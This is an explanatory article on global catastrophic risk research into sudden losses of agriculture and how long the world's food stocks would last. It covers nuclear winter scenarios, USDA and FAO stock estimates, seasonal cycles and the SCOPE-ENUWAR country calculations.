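# Loss-of-agriculture scenarios and food reserves in global catastrophic risk assessment

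## What a loss of agriculture means

A loss of agriculture is a sudden fall in world crop production, anywhere from several per cent to nearly all of it, that lasts for months or years. Soot from cities burning after a nuclear war could cause one by blocking sunlight, as could a very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. A solar storm, a cyberattack or a severe pandemic could cause one by stopping the electricity and industry that modern farming depends on. The mildest cases would resemble the worst droughts of the past sixty years, while the most severe have no precedent in crop statistics.

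Research on the loss of agriculture is part of the study of global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could harm people worldwide and perhaps bring down civilisation. Much of the interest in food comes from concern about nuclear war, because in simulations of large wars, many times more people starve than die in the explosions. Much of the recent work comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation that both studies preparation and argues for it. Its researchers rely on others for harvest statistics and the main nuclear-winter crop simulations.

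### Flow and store

People eat from new harvests and from food stocks. Harvests come in somewhere in the world in most months of the year. Food stocks are all the food already harvested or made but not yet eaten, whether in state granaries, farm silos, ships' holds or kitchen cupboards. In an ordinary year, farmers fill the stocks at harvest and people draw them down until the next one, so stocks swing widely but end the year about where they began. If harvests shrink, people use up stocks faster than farmers replace them. Global famine begins when harvests are too small to feed everyone and the stocks are gone.

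*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) considers a scenario in which every crop in the United States dies at once and nothing grows afterwards. Roads, factories and power stations keep working, but no food comes in from abroad. If Americans ate 2,100 kcal a day each, wasted much less than they do now and stopped using edible crops for animal feed and fuel, existing food would last 21 to 22 months if the loss happened in September, but almost 70 months if it happened in December. Nearly all of the difference is due to the autumn harvest of maize and soybeans, which supply almost 78 per cent of the country's crop calories.

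Few countries hold as much food per head as the United States. *The largest crop production shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that global food stocks equal just under a year of consumption, while *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of about six months.

Harvests would rarely stop altogether, so the more useful calculation has a shortfall in it, the share of normal food consumption that current production no longer covers. If the store holds $S$ months of normal consumption and the shortfall is $s$, the store lasts

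$$T = \frac{S}{s}$$

months. Take a store of six months. With no harvests at all it lasts six months, with a shortfall of 50 per cent it lasts a year, and with a shortfall of 10 per cent it lasts five years. Turned round, the same sum gives the size of store that a disaster would use up: a 10 per cent shortfall that goes on for ten years consumes twelve months of food, exactly as much as a total loss that lasts one year. The formula flatters reality somewhat. It assumes that everyone shares, and that people can eat the last tonne, although part of the store consists of working stocks, food in transit or processing that normal trade never uses up.

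A fall in crop production also need not cause a food shortfall, because only about 55 per cent of the world's crop calories reach people directly. Animals eat another 36 per cent, as García Martínez and colleagues report, and the remaining 9 per cent goes to biofuels and other uses. If people ate all of these crops themselves, the available calories would rise by about 70 per cent. The world could therefore in principle lose a fifth of its crops and still have more to eat than today, if it gave people the edible crops that now go to animals or fuel. This is called feed diversion, and governments did some of it in both world wars. Whether it would happen fast enough, and in the right places, is one of the larger uncertainties in the subject, and it can change an estimate by more than any plausible error in the crop figures.

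### Calories per person per day

Studies measure both the flow of food and the amount stored in kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels) per person per day. In 2010 the world's food supply was about 2,855 kcal per person per day, of which households wasted roughly a fifth. The minimum people could live on is, within limits, a matter of convention. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues) takes 2,100 kcal as the minimum recommended intake, and Richards uses the same ration. One prominent set of nuclear famine simulations uses 1,911 kcal, an average at which an underweight population could still do its regular work. Others use a round 2,000. All three figures are averages across infants, labourers and old people, who need very different amounts.

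The choice of calorie requirement has a fairly small effect on how long a food store lasts. A store that lasts 12 months at 2,100 kcal per person per day lasts 12.6 months at 2,000 and 13.2 months at 1,911, a difference of about five weeks across the whole range. Waste has a larger effect. Richards assumes that Americans cut the share of food that consumers waste from about 33 per cent to about 13 per cent, which makes the same food last 30 per cent longer.

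When Rivers and colleagues report that 15 per cent of caloric needs could be met in some scenario, they mean that 15 per cent of people could receive 2,100 kcal a day while everyone else receives nothing. Dividing the same supply equally would give each person 315 kcal a day, and nobody would survive on that for long. Rivers and colleagues treat their percentages as an upper bound on the share of people who would survive, since they leave out riots, hoarding, migration and continued fighting.

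People need protein, fats and vitamins as well as calories, and some proposed emergency foods are poor in one or more of these nutrients. Jehn and colleagues give the usual defence of counting calories, which is that nothing else can prevent a famine if people don't get enough of them.

### Four quantities that describe a scenario

Researchers sort the causes into two main groups. In an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario (ASRS), soot, sulphates or dust high in the atmosphere sharply cut the sunlight that reaches the ground worldwide, and the climate turns cold and dry. In global catastrophic infrastructure loss (GCIL), something disables electricity and industry over much of the world, and farmers lose their fertiliser, pesticides, pumps and machines. A full-scale nuclear war could bring both. Multiple breadbasket failure, in which several major grain regions have poor harvests in the same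 year, falls outside these groups, and bad weather alone could cause it.

The most important features of a loss-of-agriculture scenario, whatever its cause, are the share of production lost, how suddenly the loss comes, how long it lasts, and whether transport and trade still work.

The *share lost* varies widely between cases. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that if infrastructure loss left farmers with no industrial inputs, they would lose 35 per cent of their rice, 37 of their wheat, 41 of their soybeans and 48 of their maize. The same researchers estimate that the worst nuclear winter, the years of cold and darkness that soot from a large nuclear war could cause, would reduce staple crops by up to about 90 per cent.

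*Suddenness* decides how much time there is to react, and the worst harvest can come years after the event that causes it. In *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security*, Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues (2020) simulated a war between India and Pakistan that sends 5 teragrams (Tg, or million tonnes) of soot into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight drops most in the first or second year, but the oceans cool slowly, so the worst harvest comes in the fourth. Richards instead assumes that all crops die instantly and concedes that this is unrealistic, but the assumption serves as a stress test.

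Whether a crop loss leads to famine depends on how long it lasts. In the same simulation by Jägermeyr and colleagues, reserves and trade largely absorb the loss in the first year. But crops take 10 to 15 years to recover, and by the fifth year the maize and wheat available to people have fallen by more than 20 per cent in 71 countries with 1.3 billion inhabitants in total.

*Transport and trade* are easy to overlook because they depend on ports, railways and governments, while the other quantities describe fields. About a quarter of the world's food crosses a border. In a network model of trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues found that most countries would lose between half and all of their imports of these crops after a war that produced 37 Tg of soot. Rivers and colleagues modelled the same crop loss, from a nuclear winter caused by 150 Tg of soot, with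 and without international food trade. With rationing, feed diversion and less waste in both cases, the world could meet 69 per cent of its caloric needs if trade continued and 51 per cent if it stopped.

### The record since 1961

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) has crop statistics for nearly every country from 1961 onwards, and these give a sense of scale. Jägermeyr and colleagues added up the calories in the four great staples, maize, wheat, rice and soybeans, and found that the largest yearly fall was 4.6 per cent, in 2012. The worst year after their simulated war, at 12.4 per cent, is 2.7 times as bad. (The paper's abstract has "quadruple", which the figures in its body do not support.)

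Jehn and colleagues used the same statistics, up to 2023, to find the worst year for crop production in each of 197 countries and what caused it. They converted 27 crops into calories, drew a smooth trend through each country's production using the seven years on either side, and counted a shock when output fell below both the trend and the previous year's level. To find the causes, they used a language model to search for documents about each crisis, then read the documents themselves.

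Their largest world shock is just over 5.5 per cent, in 1988. It differs from the 2012 figure because they count many more crops, including sugar cane, potatoes and cassava, and measure against a local trend instead of a long-run average. In both results, no year since 1961 has reduced the world's crop calories by much more than a twentieth.

In 1988, drought cut crop production in the United States by 29 per cent. The country then grew about a fifth of the world's crop calories, so the drought alone reduced world production by about 6 per cent, which was nearly all of that year's global shock.

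Large falls in agricultural production are routine in individual countries and continents. Countries' worst years on record brought an average fall of 29 per cent, with extremes of 70 per cent in Zimbabwe in 1992 and 80 per cent in Botswana. At least one country loses 5 per cent or more of its production every year, and at least one continent does so every 1.8 years on average. Climate, mostly drought, is the most common cause, and its share of the worst shocks has grown from about a quarter in the 1960s to 50–60 per cent in the 2000s and 2010s.

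The world total stays stable because these failures mostly cancel out. Much of Africa, the Middle East, Central Asia and northern South America tends to have good harvests when the rest of the world has bad ones, and vice versa. Jehn and colleagues call this a buffer, but it protects only against causes that affect some regions and not others. A darkened sky would affect nearly all the big producers at once. The buffer may also be changing. Brazil's harvests moved opposite to the world's over the full period, but moved with them from 2003 to 2023.

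A sixty-three-year record is short, and this one leaves out the worst years of the twentieth century. World food available per head fell by an estimated 5 to 12 per cent between the start and end of the Second World War, and many European countries lost 20 to 40 per cent of their production. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 probably did serious damage too, but the yield records are too sparse to tell how much.

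| Event | What fell | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | World calories from four staples (Jägermeyr and colleagues) | 4.6% |
| 1988 | World calories from 27 crops (Jehn and colleagues) | just over 5.5% |
| Second World War | World food available per head (Jehn and colleagues) | 5–12% |
| Simulated war, 5 Tg of soot | World calories from four staples, worst year (Jägermeyr and colleagues) | 12.4% |
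| Estimated infrastructure loss | Yield of each of four staples (García Martínez and colleagues) | 35–48% |
| Simulated war, 150 Tg of soot | World staple crops, worst year (García Martínez and colleagues) | about 90% |

Simulations differ even for the smallest of these wars. The six crop models that Jägermeyr and colleagues ran give an average loss of 10.8 per cent over the first five years, while another model gives 7 per cent. Either would be a larger loss than in any single year since 1961, sustained for five years.

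Jehn and colleagues conclude that global shocks above 5 per cent are possible and plausible, and the historical data support this. The data are weak evidence of how likely a loss of 20 or 90 per cent is, because a single point above 5 per cent cannot show where the tail of the distribution ends, and because nuclear winter or a failed power grid would work through mechanisms that no year in the data contains. The data are better evidence of what governments and markets have so far absorbed.

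### Global catastrophic food failure

Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, named the events beyond that range "global catastrophic food failures". Such a failure is a food shortage that begins rapidly, lasts several years, cuts the world's food supply by 5 to 10 per cent or more, and is too severe for governments and private companies to manage without extraordinary measures.

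In an ordinary food crisis, the missing food exists somewhere else, and the problem is paying for it and moving it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, negotiated grain shipments through the Black Sea, new river routes across Europe and good harvests elsewhere limited the rise in wheat prices. Many of the deadliest famines did not begin with a large gap in supply. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. The countryside had enough food, on average, to prevent severe famine, but the state took too much of it for the cities. In South Sudan in 2017, crop production fell by only 8.3 per cent, but the withholding of food aid as a weapon of war helped bring on a famine. A global catastrophic food failure could involve all of this cruelty and mismanagement, with no well-supplied region to send help.

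The lower end of the size criterion would include the 1988 loss of just over 5.5 per cent, which caused no world famine because stores covered a single bad year. The definition therefore has to rely heavily on duration. The coping criterion is even looser, because coping depends on how people respond. The same harvest might be a catastrophe if exporters close their borders and a severe but survivable emergency if they do not. This makes the term hard to apply in advance, but it also includes that response in the definition, where it probably belongs.

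Wescombe and colleagues list possible triggers including sunlight reduction, simultaneous bad harvests that cut yields by more than 10 per cent, and a breakdown in trade and farm supplies that could lower staple production by up to 40 per cent. They also list a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. Such a collapse could eliminate half of the area suited to wheat and maize. They cite forecasts that put the chance of a large climate-changing eruption, of a nuclear war and of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation at over 10 per cent each within the century. The chance of one of these events causing a food failure is lower by some unknown amount, since a nuclear war, for instance, might burn too few cities to cool the climate much.

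## How much food the world has in store

Published estimates of the world's food stores range from about two months' supply to almost a year's. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the estimates count and the time of year they describe. The rest arises because nobody measures large parts of these stores.

### Who holds the food and who counts it

Governments hold some of the world's stored food as reserves. Farmers keep grain in silos to sell later in the year, and traders, mills and feed makers keep enough to run without interruption. The rest is in warehouses, shops and homes.

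Statistics cover the start of this chain much better than the end. Grain keeps for years, is stored in bulk and moves market prices, so governments have good reason to count it. The most closely watched count is the monthly *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026), or WASDE, from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). USDA calculates each stock figure by adding the harvest and imports to the stock at the start of the season, then subtracting what the country used and exported. For Chinese maize in the 2025/26 season, it starts with 191.9 million tonnes, adds a harvest of 301.2 million and imports of 6.0 million, and subtracts 321.0 million for use and almost nothing for exports, which leaves about 178 million tonnes.

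These stock figures exclude grain once someone mills it, feeds it to animals or turns it into fuel. Flour in a bakery and pasta in a kitchen cupboard therefore count as consumed, and so do some cargoes at sea. USDA's May 2026 forecast puts world exports of wheat and coarse grains (maize, barley, sorghum and similar crops) about 15 million tonnes above imports. Part of the gap comes from misreporting and mismatched calendars, and part is grain still on ships, but the calculation counts all of it as consumed.

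Stocks of other foods are counted separately or not at all. USDA expects 124.3 million tonnes of soybeans to be in store at the end of the 2026/27 season, which contain roughly enough energy to feed everyone for a month at 2,100 kcal a day. Neither USDA nor FAO has comparable world data on food in shops and homes. The amounts in any one place may be small. Leaf wrote in *Food and Nutrition in the Aftermath of Nuclear War* (1986) that more than three-quarters of Massachusetts's food came from other states and that supplies on hand would last only a few days.

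Even the grain figures are less precise than they look. The United States has unusually good data and surveys its grain stores every quarter. Yet the September 2026 survey led USDA to raise its figure for maize left over from earlier harvests by 173 million bushels (about 4.4 million tonnes), or 8 per cent of the 54 million tonnes it had expected in May. For other countries, USDA's *Grain* (2026) lists its sources as foreign governments' statistics, reports from American agricultural attachés and the department's own research.

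Where no survey exists, analysts calculate the stock by subtracting estimated use from estimated supply, so errors accumulate from year to year. If China used 1 per cent more maize each year than the estimates show, the error would be only 3.2 million tonnes a year, but after ten years the estimated stock would include 32 million tonnes that did not exist, or 18 per cent of the total.

### Grain stocks in 2026

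The world uses close to 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year. In August 2026, USDA's *WASDE* (2026) forecast that 772.5 million tonnes would remain in store at the end of the 2026/27 season, which is 25.9 per cent of a year's use, or just over three months' supply. In November, FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecast that stocks would rise by 17.2 million tonnes, or 1.8 per cent, implying a total of roughly 970 million tonnes. FAO's ratio of stocks to use is 32.4 per cent, or nearly four months' supply.

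The gap of about 200 million tonnes roughly equals USDA's entire estimate of rice stocks. Rice accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, since FAO expects stocks of 216.5 million tonnes and USDA expects 198.5 million. For coarse grains in 2025/26, FAO forecast stocks of 372 million tonnes, while USDA later estimated 329 million. Both organisations must use judgement where governments do not report their stocks, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

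Forecasts also change a good deal within a season. Earlier in the season, FAO expected stocks of 947.2 million tonnes and a stocks-to-use ratio of 31.6 per cent, according to Rural Voice's *FAO Cuts 2026 Global Cereal Output Forecast by 3.4 MT*. Its stock forecast has since risen by more than the change it expects in stocks over the whole year.

Early in 2026, after record harvests of wheat, coarse grains and rice, FAO expected the ratio of cereal stocks to use to reach its highest level since 2001. Stocks would be smaller if a disaster struck in a decade of poorer harvests.

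A month of use also includes grain that people don't eat. FAO expected people to eat only 15 per cent of the coarse grains used in 2025/26, with 59 per cent going to animals and the rest to fuel, seed and other uses. If feed grain were diverted to people, stocks would last longer than the number of months calculated from current use.

### China's share

China has about a sixth of the world's people and, by USDA's figures, about half of its stored wheat and coarse grains. The table shows USDA's May 2026 forecast of stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season, in millions of tonnes.

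| | World | China | World without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 275.0 | 120.9 | 154.2 |
| Coarse grains | 309.2 | 166.8 | 142.4 |
| Both | 584.2 | 287.7 | 296.5 |
| Both, as a share of yearly use | 24% | 57% | 15% |

China has nearly seven months of its own use in store, while the rest of the world has less than two. The table does not include rice, but the same USDA forecast puts world rice stocks at 193 million tonnes. If China also holds about half of the rice, the rest of the world holds about 390 million tonnes of grain, half the headline figure.

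China holds the largest share of the world's grain stocks but does not publish the size of its state reserves, so its stock is one of the least certain parts of the world total. If USDA's figure for China were wrong by a fifth, the estimate of the world's stock of wheat and coarse grains would be wrong by about a tenth. The estimates for China have also been falling. USDA put China's share of the world stock of these grains at 57 per cent at the start of the 2024/25 season and forecasts 49 per cent for the end of 2026/27. Over the same three seasons, stocks in the rest of the world grew by about 29 million tonnes.

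The total without China is more useful for most purposes, because nothing in China's present trade suggests that its reserves would be available to other countries. In 2026/27 China is expected to export about 1 million tonnes of wheat and almost no coarse grain, and to import about 31 million tonnes of the two combined.

### The yearly cycle

Most of the world's grain is harvested during the northern summer and autumn. India starts its wheat harvest around April, China and the United States around the beginning of June, and Russia and the European Union around July. The American maize harvest follows in September. Southern harvests fill only a small part of the gap between northern ones. Australia and Argentina together grow 6 per cent of the world's wheat, and Brazil, Argentina and South Africa grow 16 per cent of its maize.

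Do, Anderson and Brorsen (2010), in *The World's Wheat Supply*, tracked world wheat stocks from 2004 to 2008. Stocks were highest in October and lowest in May, ranging from about 2 to 6.6 months of consumption. Because harvests are spread over the year, stocks swing much less than the twelve months of consumption they would if all wheat were harvested on the same day. Even so, the world could have less than a third as much wheat in store if a disaster struck in May rather than October.

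USDA's and FAO's world totals add up national stocks measured at different times of year. A marketing year begins with a country's main harvest, so the "ending stocks" in the tables are carryover stocks, the grain left just before new grain arrives. That point falls at the end of May for American wheat, the end of August for American maize and the end of February for Argentine maize. USDA warns that its world total does not represent the world's stocks at any fixed date.

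The direction of the resulting error is easy to work out. Let $S_i(t)$ be the grain that country $i$ holds at time $t$. Then

$$\sum_i \min_t S_i(t) \le \min_t \sum_i S_i(t).$$

The published total for world food stocks is roughly the sum of each country's yearly low. Because countries do not all run low in the same week, this sum is smaller than the lowest level the whole world's stock actually reaches.

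The world total includes only the American maize left in store at the end of August, which on USDA's figures will be about 50 million tonnes in 2026/27. USDA expects the United States to use and export about 412 million tonnes that year, or 34 million a month. If that pace is even, about 150 million tonnes will still be in store at the end of May. Adding the uncounted 100 million tonnes to USDA's August forecast would raise the world's grain from 3.1 months of use to about 3.5. Counting other crops in mid-season would raise it further.

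### Why the published estimates differ

Leaf's estimate, the oldest and lowest, used FAO figures from the mid-1980s to put the world's cereal stores at about two months' supply, and put American food stores at about a year's. The world figure covers only cereals, and FAO's current ratio of cereal stocks to use is nearly twice as high, though some of that increase may come from better counting rather than larger stocks. The American figure is well below Richards's 21 to almost 70 months, which assume rationing, less waste and the diversion of animal feed to people.

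Do, Anderson and Brorsen's range covers only wheat, in years when stocks were low. USDA forecasts that wheat stocks in 2026/27 will equal about four months of use just before harvest, twice the low end of that range. Using wheat to represent all grain also overstates reserves, because wheat carryover stocks equal 33 per cent of yearly use, compared with 19 per cent for coarse grains.

Denkenberger and Pearce (2015), in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, started from this wheat cycle and added about four months for other food, including what shops and households hold, wild animals and draft animals. That gives about six months of food in May and almost eleven in October. The added four months are the least certain part of the estimate, because they consist largely of things that no statistical office counts. People would also have to hunt the wild animals, so they hardly count as stored food.

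García Martínez and colleagues use six months and Jehn and colleagues cite just under a year, the two ends of this range. Both figures are correct, but for different seasons, so using either one without stating when the disaster strikes requires a large assumption about its timing.

Laio, Ridolfi and D'Odorico (2016), in *The Past and Future of Food Stocks*, took a broader approach. They used FAO data to reconstruct fifty years of stocks for 92 products, and converted them all into calories so they could be added together. The world has between six and eight months of food in store, depending on the daily ration. The range across regions is much wider, from about 4 months in Africa to about 32 in Oceania, which has large grain exports and a small population. Over the fifty years, stocks per person stayed fairly steady and differences between countries narrowed.

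Their figures are for the end of December, a few months after the northern harvest. If all food followed the seasonal pattern of wheat, six to eight months of food at that point would shrink to roughly three to five by the end of May. This correction is crude because livestock products and tropical crops follow different seasonal patterns, but it is better than treating a December figure as the amount available all year.

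| Estimate | What it counts | Time of year | Months of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | Cereals, mid-1980s | Not specified | About 2 |
| Do, Anderson and Brorsen | Wheat, 2004–2008 | May to October | 2 to 6.6 |
| Denkenberger and Pearce | Grain and other food | May to October | About 6 to 11 |
| Laio, Ridolfi and D'Odorico | 92 products, in calories | End of December | 6 to 8 |
| USDA, August 2026 | All grain | Each country's pre-harvest low | 3.1 |
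| FAO, November 2026 | All cereals | Each country's pre-harvest low | 3.9 |
| USDA, May 2026 | Wheat and coarse grains outside China | Each country's pre-harvest low | 1.8 |

A reasonable estimate is that the world has enough food in store for three to six months of normal consumption in late spring and seven to eleven months in autumn. The upper ends of these ranges are less certain because they depend on Denkenberger and Pearce's estimate of four months of food other than grain.

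### How much of the total people could use

Some of this food is working stock. Mills need grain in their bins, ports need enough to load a ship, and shops need something on the shelves. World grain trade is about 524 million tonnes a year, so if a cargo takes a month to travel between silos, about 44 million tonnes are in transit at any time.

No official series separates working stocks from the rest, but countries and regions that hold very little grain give some idea of the minimum working stock. USDA forecasts that Southeast Asia will end the season with 17 days' worth of maize, the European Union with 26 days' worth, and Nigeria with four weeks' worth of wheat. These places manage with such small stocks by relying on steady deliveries.

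If the world needs grain equal to three weeks' use to keep food moving, that is about 170 million tonnes, or 22 per cent of USDA's total for world grain stocks. Outside China, stocks of wheat and coarse grains cover only about eight weeks' use, so the share would be more than a third. People could eventually eat this grain too, but local shortages would begin well before it ran out.

Grain can also be stored far from where it is needed. The countries that supply most of the world's exports hold a fairly small part of the stock. In 2025/26 FAO expected the major exporters' coarse-grain stocks to equal 12.9 per cent of what they used at home and exported, while world stocks equalled 23.6 per cent of world use.

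A larger total may even be a sign of trouble. Between May and November 2026, USDA raised its forecast of world wheat stocks at the end of the season from 275.0 to 280.8 million tonnes. Its forecast for Russia rose from 12.6 to 20.1 million tonnes and for Ukraine from 4.5 to 7.3 million (Good, 2026, *USDA Cuts Black Sea Wheat Exports as Global Trade Slows*). The war had disrupted shipping, so grain that both countries would normally have exported was piling up at home. The forecast for the rest of the world fell by about 4.5 million tonnes.

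## How long stored food lasts when harvests fail

If every harvest stopped, the time until stored food ran out would depend on how many calories were in store, how many people were eating them and how much each person ate. With $F$ kilocalories in store, $N$ people and a ration of $D$ kilocalories per person per day, the store lasts

$$T = \frac{F}{N D}$$

days. A kilogram of cereals contains about 3,420 kcal, so 100 million tonnes contain 342 trillion kcal. At 2,100 kcal each, the world's 8.2 billion people need about 17 trillion kcal a day, which means that 100 million tonnes of cereals would feed everyone for about 20 days. On that basis, the 772.5 million tonnes of grain that USDA expects to remain at the end of the 2026/27 season would last about five months, against just over three at the present rate of use, which includes animal feed and fuel.

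If farmers still harvest something, stores only have to cover the gap. Let $P$ be the calories that new harvests supply each day. Then

$$T = \frac{F}{ND - P} = \frac{F/ND}{1 - P/ND} = \frac{S}{s},$$

which is the earlier formula, with $S$ as the time the store would last without any harvests and $s$ as the shortfall.

The milder the harvest failure, the more rationing extends food stores, because stores need to cover only the gap between what people eat and what harvests supply. Suppose people normally eat 2,800 kcal a day and harvests supply 1,400, so that stores must supply the other 1,400. If everyone ate a quarter less, or 2,100 kcal, stores would need to supply only 700 and would last twice as long. With no harvests at all, the same cut would make stores last only a third longer.

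Shortfalls also change from year to year. The store runs out at the time $T$ when the shortfalls so far add up to its size:

$$\int_0^T s(t)\,dt = S.$$

If a population has six months of food in store and harvests fall 10, 30 and 50 per cent short of normal consumption in three successive years, the first two years use up 4.8 months of food. The remaining 1.2 months run out about ten weeks into the third year. If people had eaten 10 per cent less than normal from the start, the store would have lasted until nine months into that year. The first year of a slowly worsening disaster may look manageable, but eating less during it leaves more food for later.

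### Counting the days in fifteen countries

Cropper and Harwell (1985), in *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, calculated how long each country's food would last if it had no harvests or imports for a year. They examined 15 countries, with about 63 per cent of the world's people, in detail and another 120 with a simpler method. Their work was part of SCOPE-ENUWAR, a mid-1980s study of the environmental effects of nuclear war by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries took part in the study.

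The estimates assume that no grain is fed to animals and that each person eats 2,000 kcal a day, the least that could keep people alive for long, with 1,500 kcal from cereals and 500 from animal products. They give how long the cereals would last from three points in the farming year: just before the harvest, when only carryover stocks remain; just after it, when the full crop is in store; and midway between the two.

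How long stored food lasts depends partly on when in the year a war starts. For example, an imaginary country harvests 96 million tonnes of grain once a year and eats 8 million tonnes a month. It has 8 million tonnes left when the new harvest begins, so a war that stopped farming then would leave it with one month of food. Midway through the year it holds 52 million tonnes, or 6.5 months of food, and just after the harvest it holds 96 million, or twelve months. If the same crop came in two equal harvests, the country would never have more than about six months of food in store, but in a normal year it would wait less time for the next harvest.

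The results for real countries rest on data from around 1980. The midway figures include one month's normal imports.

| Country | Cereals: carryover only (days) | Cereals: midway (days) | Cereals: full harvest (days) | Beef at 500 kcal a day (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 988 | 1,935 | 2,866 | 347 |
| United States | 579 | 1,290 | 2,000 | 329 |
| Australia | 566 | 1,211 | 1,856 | 1,219 |
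| Soviet Union | 98 | 622 | 1,113 | 292 |
| Argentina | 66 | 586 | 1,105 | 1,391 |
| United Kingdom | 136 | 382 | 600 | 161 |
| China | 86 | 274 | 456 | 40 |
| Brazil | 17 | 233 | 433 | 557 |
| Japan | 153 | 201 | 190 | 28 |
| Kenya | 25 | 141 | 251 | 500 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 137 | 241 | 119 |
| Costa Rica | 23 | 135 | 224 | 745 |
| Philippines | 36 | 119 | 179 | 29 |
| India | 28 | 113 | 185 | 200 |
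| Indonesia | 37 | 67 | 67 | 32 |

Only Canada, the United States and Australia could have fed their whole populations for a year from carryover stocks alone. Six countries could have done so midway through the year, but they had only about a fifth of the table's total population. The date of the war matters most for countries that grow a lot and carry little over. Argentina's cereals would have lasted 66 days or three years, depending on the date. Japan's cereals would have lasted longer midway through the year than after a full harvest because Japan imported more grain than it grew.

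The American figures, 19 to 66 months, are close to the 21 to almost 70 months that Richards calculated forty years later. The agreement is partly luck, since the population, harvests and assumed diets all differ, but it suggests that large food stores are a lasting feature of American farming.

Other entries are probably out of date. Cropper and Harwell used a Chinese carryover of 53 million tonnes, or 19 per cent of a harvest, whereas USDA now puts China's wheat and coarse grain stocks at nearly seven months of use. They had no measured carryover for Costa Rica, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, so they assumed 10 per cent of production, the average for India, China and Brazil. They used the same 10 per cent for the other 120 countries. The results for these countries therefore depend mostly on how much each one grew per person.

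Cropper and Harwell found that most people in the 135 countries lived where food stores would not last a year, even with the cereal ration cut to 1,000 kcal. *Nuclear Famine* (Harwell and Harwell, 1986), which summarised the project's results, reported that the main grain exporters could in principle feed their survivors for a few years. Most other countries had half a year's food or less, and only a few weeks' to a few months' worth just before a harvest.

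Cropper and Harwell calculated what would follow if a country lost a whole year's crops, but did not claim that every country would. They thought a complete loss unlikely in the Philippines and expected Argentina's climate to change much less than Europe's. Their results do not depend on any particular climate model. Someone who thinks nuclear winter would be mild can still use the table for a bad harvest by dividing the days by the fraction of the crop lost.

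Cropper and Harwell assumed that weapons would destroy food and people in equal proportions, between 25 and 75 per cent of each, in the seven countries they treated as possible targets. This leaves the number of days that stored food would last unchanged, and the assumption has a large effect on the estimates for those countries. Survivors would have more food each if the bombs hit cities but spared rural grain silos, and less if ports and grain terminals burned while people sheltered. Cropper and Harwell had good information on where some countries could store grain but little on where the grain actually was.

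The project also estimated how many people new harvests could feed after the first year, once stores had run out. Harwell and Harwell (1985), in *Integration of Effects on Human Populations*, combined the results for the 15 countries. Without imports or normal supplies of fuel and fertiliser, but with an unchanged climate, harvests could support between 60 and 130 per cent of the existing population. The upper figure exceeds 100 because people would eat grain previously fed to animals. With a few degrees of cooling and less rain as well, the range fell to between 30 and 80 per cent. These ranges depend on the researchers' judgement of how vulnerable each country's farming was, so they are much less certain than the calculations of how long stores would last.

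### Person-years and the choice of who eats

The number of days a store lasts assumes that everyone eats from it until it is empty. If the disaster lasts longer than that, everyone starves at about the same time. Cropper and Harwell therefore also measured stores in person-years, where one person-year is the food that keeps one person alive for a year:

$$Y = \frac{F}{365\,D}.$$

At 2,100 kcal a day, 100 million tonnes of cereals provide about 450 million person-years of food. A store that feeds 8.2 billion people for six months holds 4.1 billion person-years. The same store could feed 4.1 billion people for one year or 820 million for five, so who survives depends on how the food is distributed.

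If a disaster lasts twelve months and enough food is stored to feed everyone for six, sharing it equally saves the fewest lives. If everyone eats normally, the food runs out halfway through. If it is rationed to last the year, everyone gets about 1,050 kcal a day, on which few people would survive. The most people survive if half the population is fully fed and the other half gets nothing from the first day. Cropper and Harwell call this optimal distribution and assume it in their estimates of survivors. They considered it highly unlikely in practice and used it to find the physical upper limit on how many people could survive.

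They tested how much worse the result would be with less ruthless distribution, using India's carryover stocks and a cereal ration of 1,233 kcal, roughly what Indians were then eating. With optimal distribution, the stock would keep 82 million people alive for a year, out of 685 million. If everyone ate normally for the first two weeks and optimal distribution began only then, the number would fall to 56 million. The loss is easy to check, because 685 million people eating for 14 days use up 26 million person-years. If 2 per cent of the population ate or hoarded 3,000 kcal a day, the number would fall to 54 million. (This test starts from a somewhat larger Indian stock than the country table does, so the proportions are more useful than the totals.)

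A two-week delay thus reduces the number of possible survivors by almost a third. Indians had only four weeks of cereals just before a harvest, so two weeks of normal eating used up a large part of their supply. The same delay would matter far less in a country with a large store.

National borders also reduce the number of people that stored food can keep alive. In the midway case, the 15 countries have about 1.4 billion person-years of stored food after Cropper and Harwell's allowance for destruction, and about 2.1 billion people survive the bombs. If the countries shared all their food, it could keep about 68 per cent of the survivors alive for a year. Without trade, it could keep only about 55 per cent alive, which is about 280 million fewer people, because the United States, Canada and a few others have more than their own survivors can eat in that time. An exporter that expected harvests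 to fail again the next year would have a reason to keep its surplus.

### The US government's review

The SCOPE findings led the US government to ask for an independent evaluation. The Committee on Interagency Radiation Research and Policy Coordination and USDA set up a panel of agricultural scientists, whose judgement appears in the committee's *Review of SCOPE 28 Report on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1988). The panel ran its own simulations of American maize and soybeans and agreed that a war in the growing season could wipe out most crops in the northern mid-latitudes if temperatures fell by 5 to 15°C. It also accepted that food shortages could kill more people than any other effect of the war.

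The panel's main complaint was that the food calculations were "implausibly optimistic". It doubted that survivors would share food perfectly, feed no grain to animals and live on a diet that was three-quarters cereal. Mills and processing plants would be in ruins, and people used to processed food might not manage on raw grain. The panel expected most food stored in the open to be lost, and it thought that fallout could make animal products useless for years, or decades in some areas. It also thought that farm production in developed countries could drop close to zero even if the climate did not change, because farmers would have no fuel, pesticides, machinery or markets.

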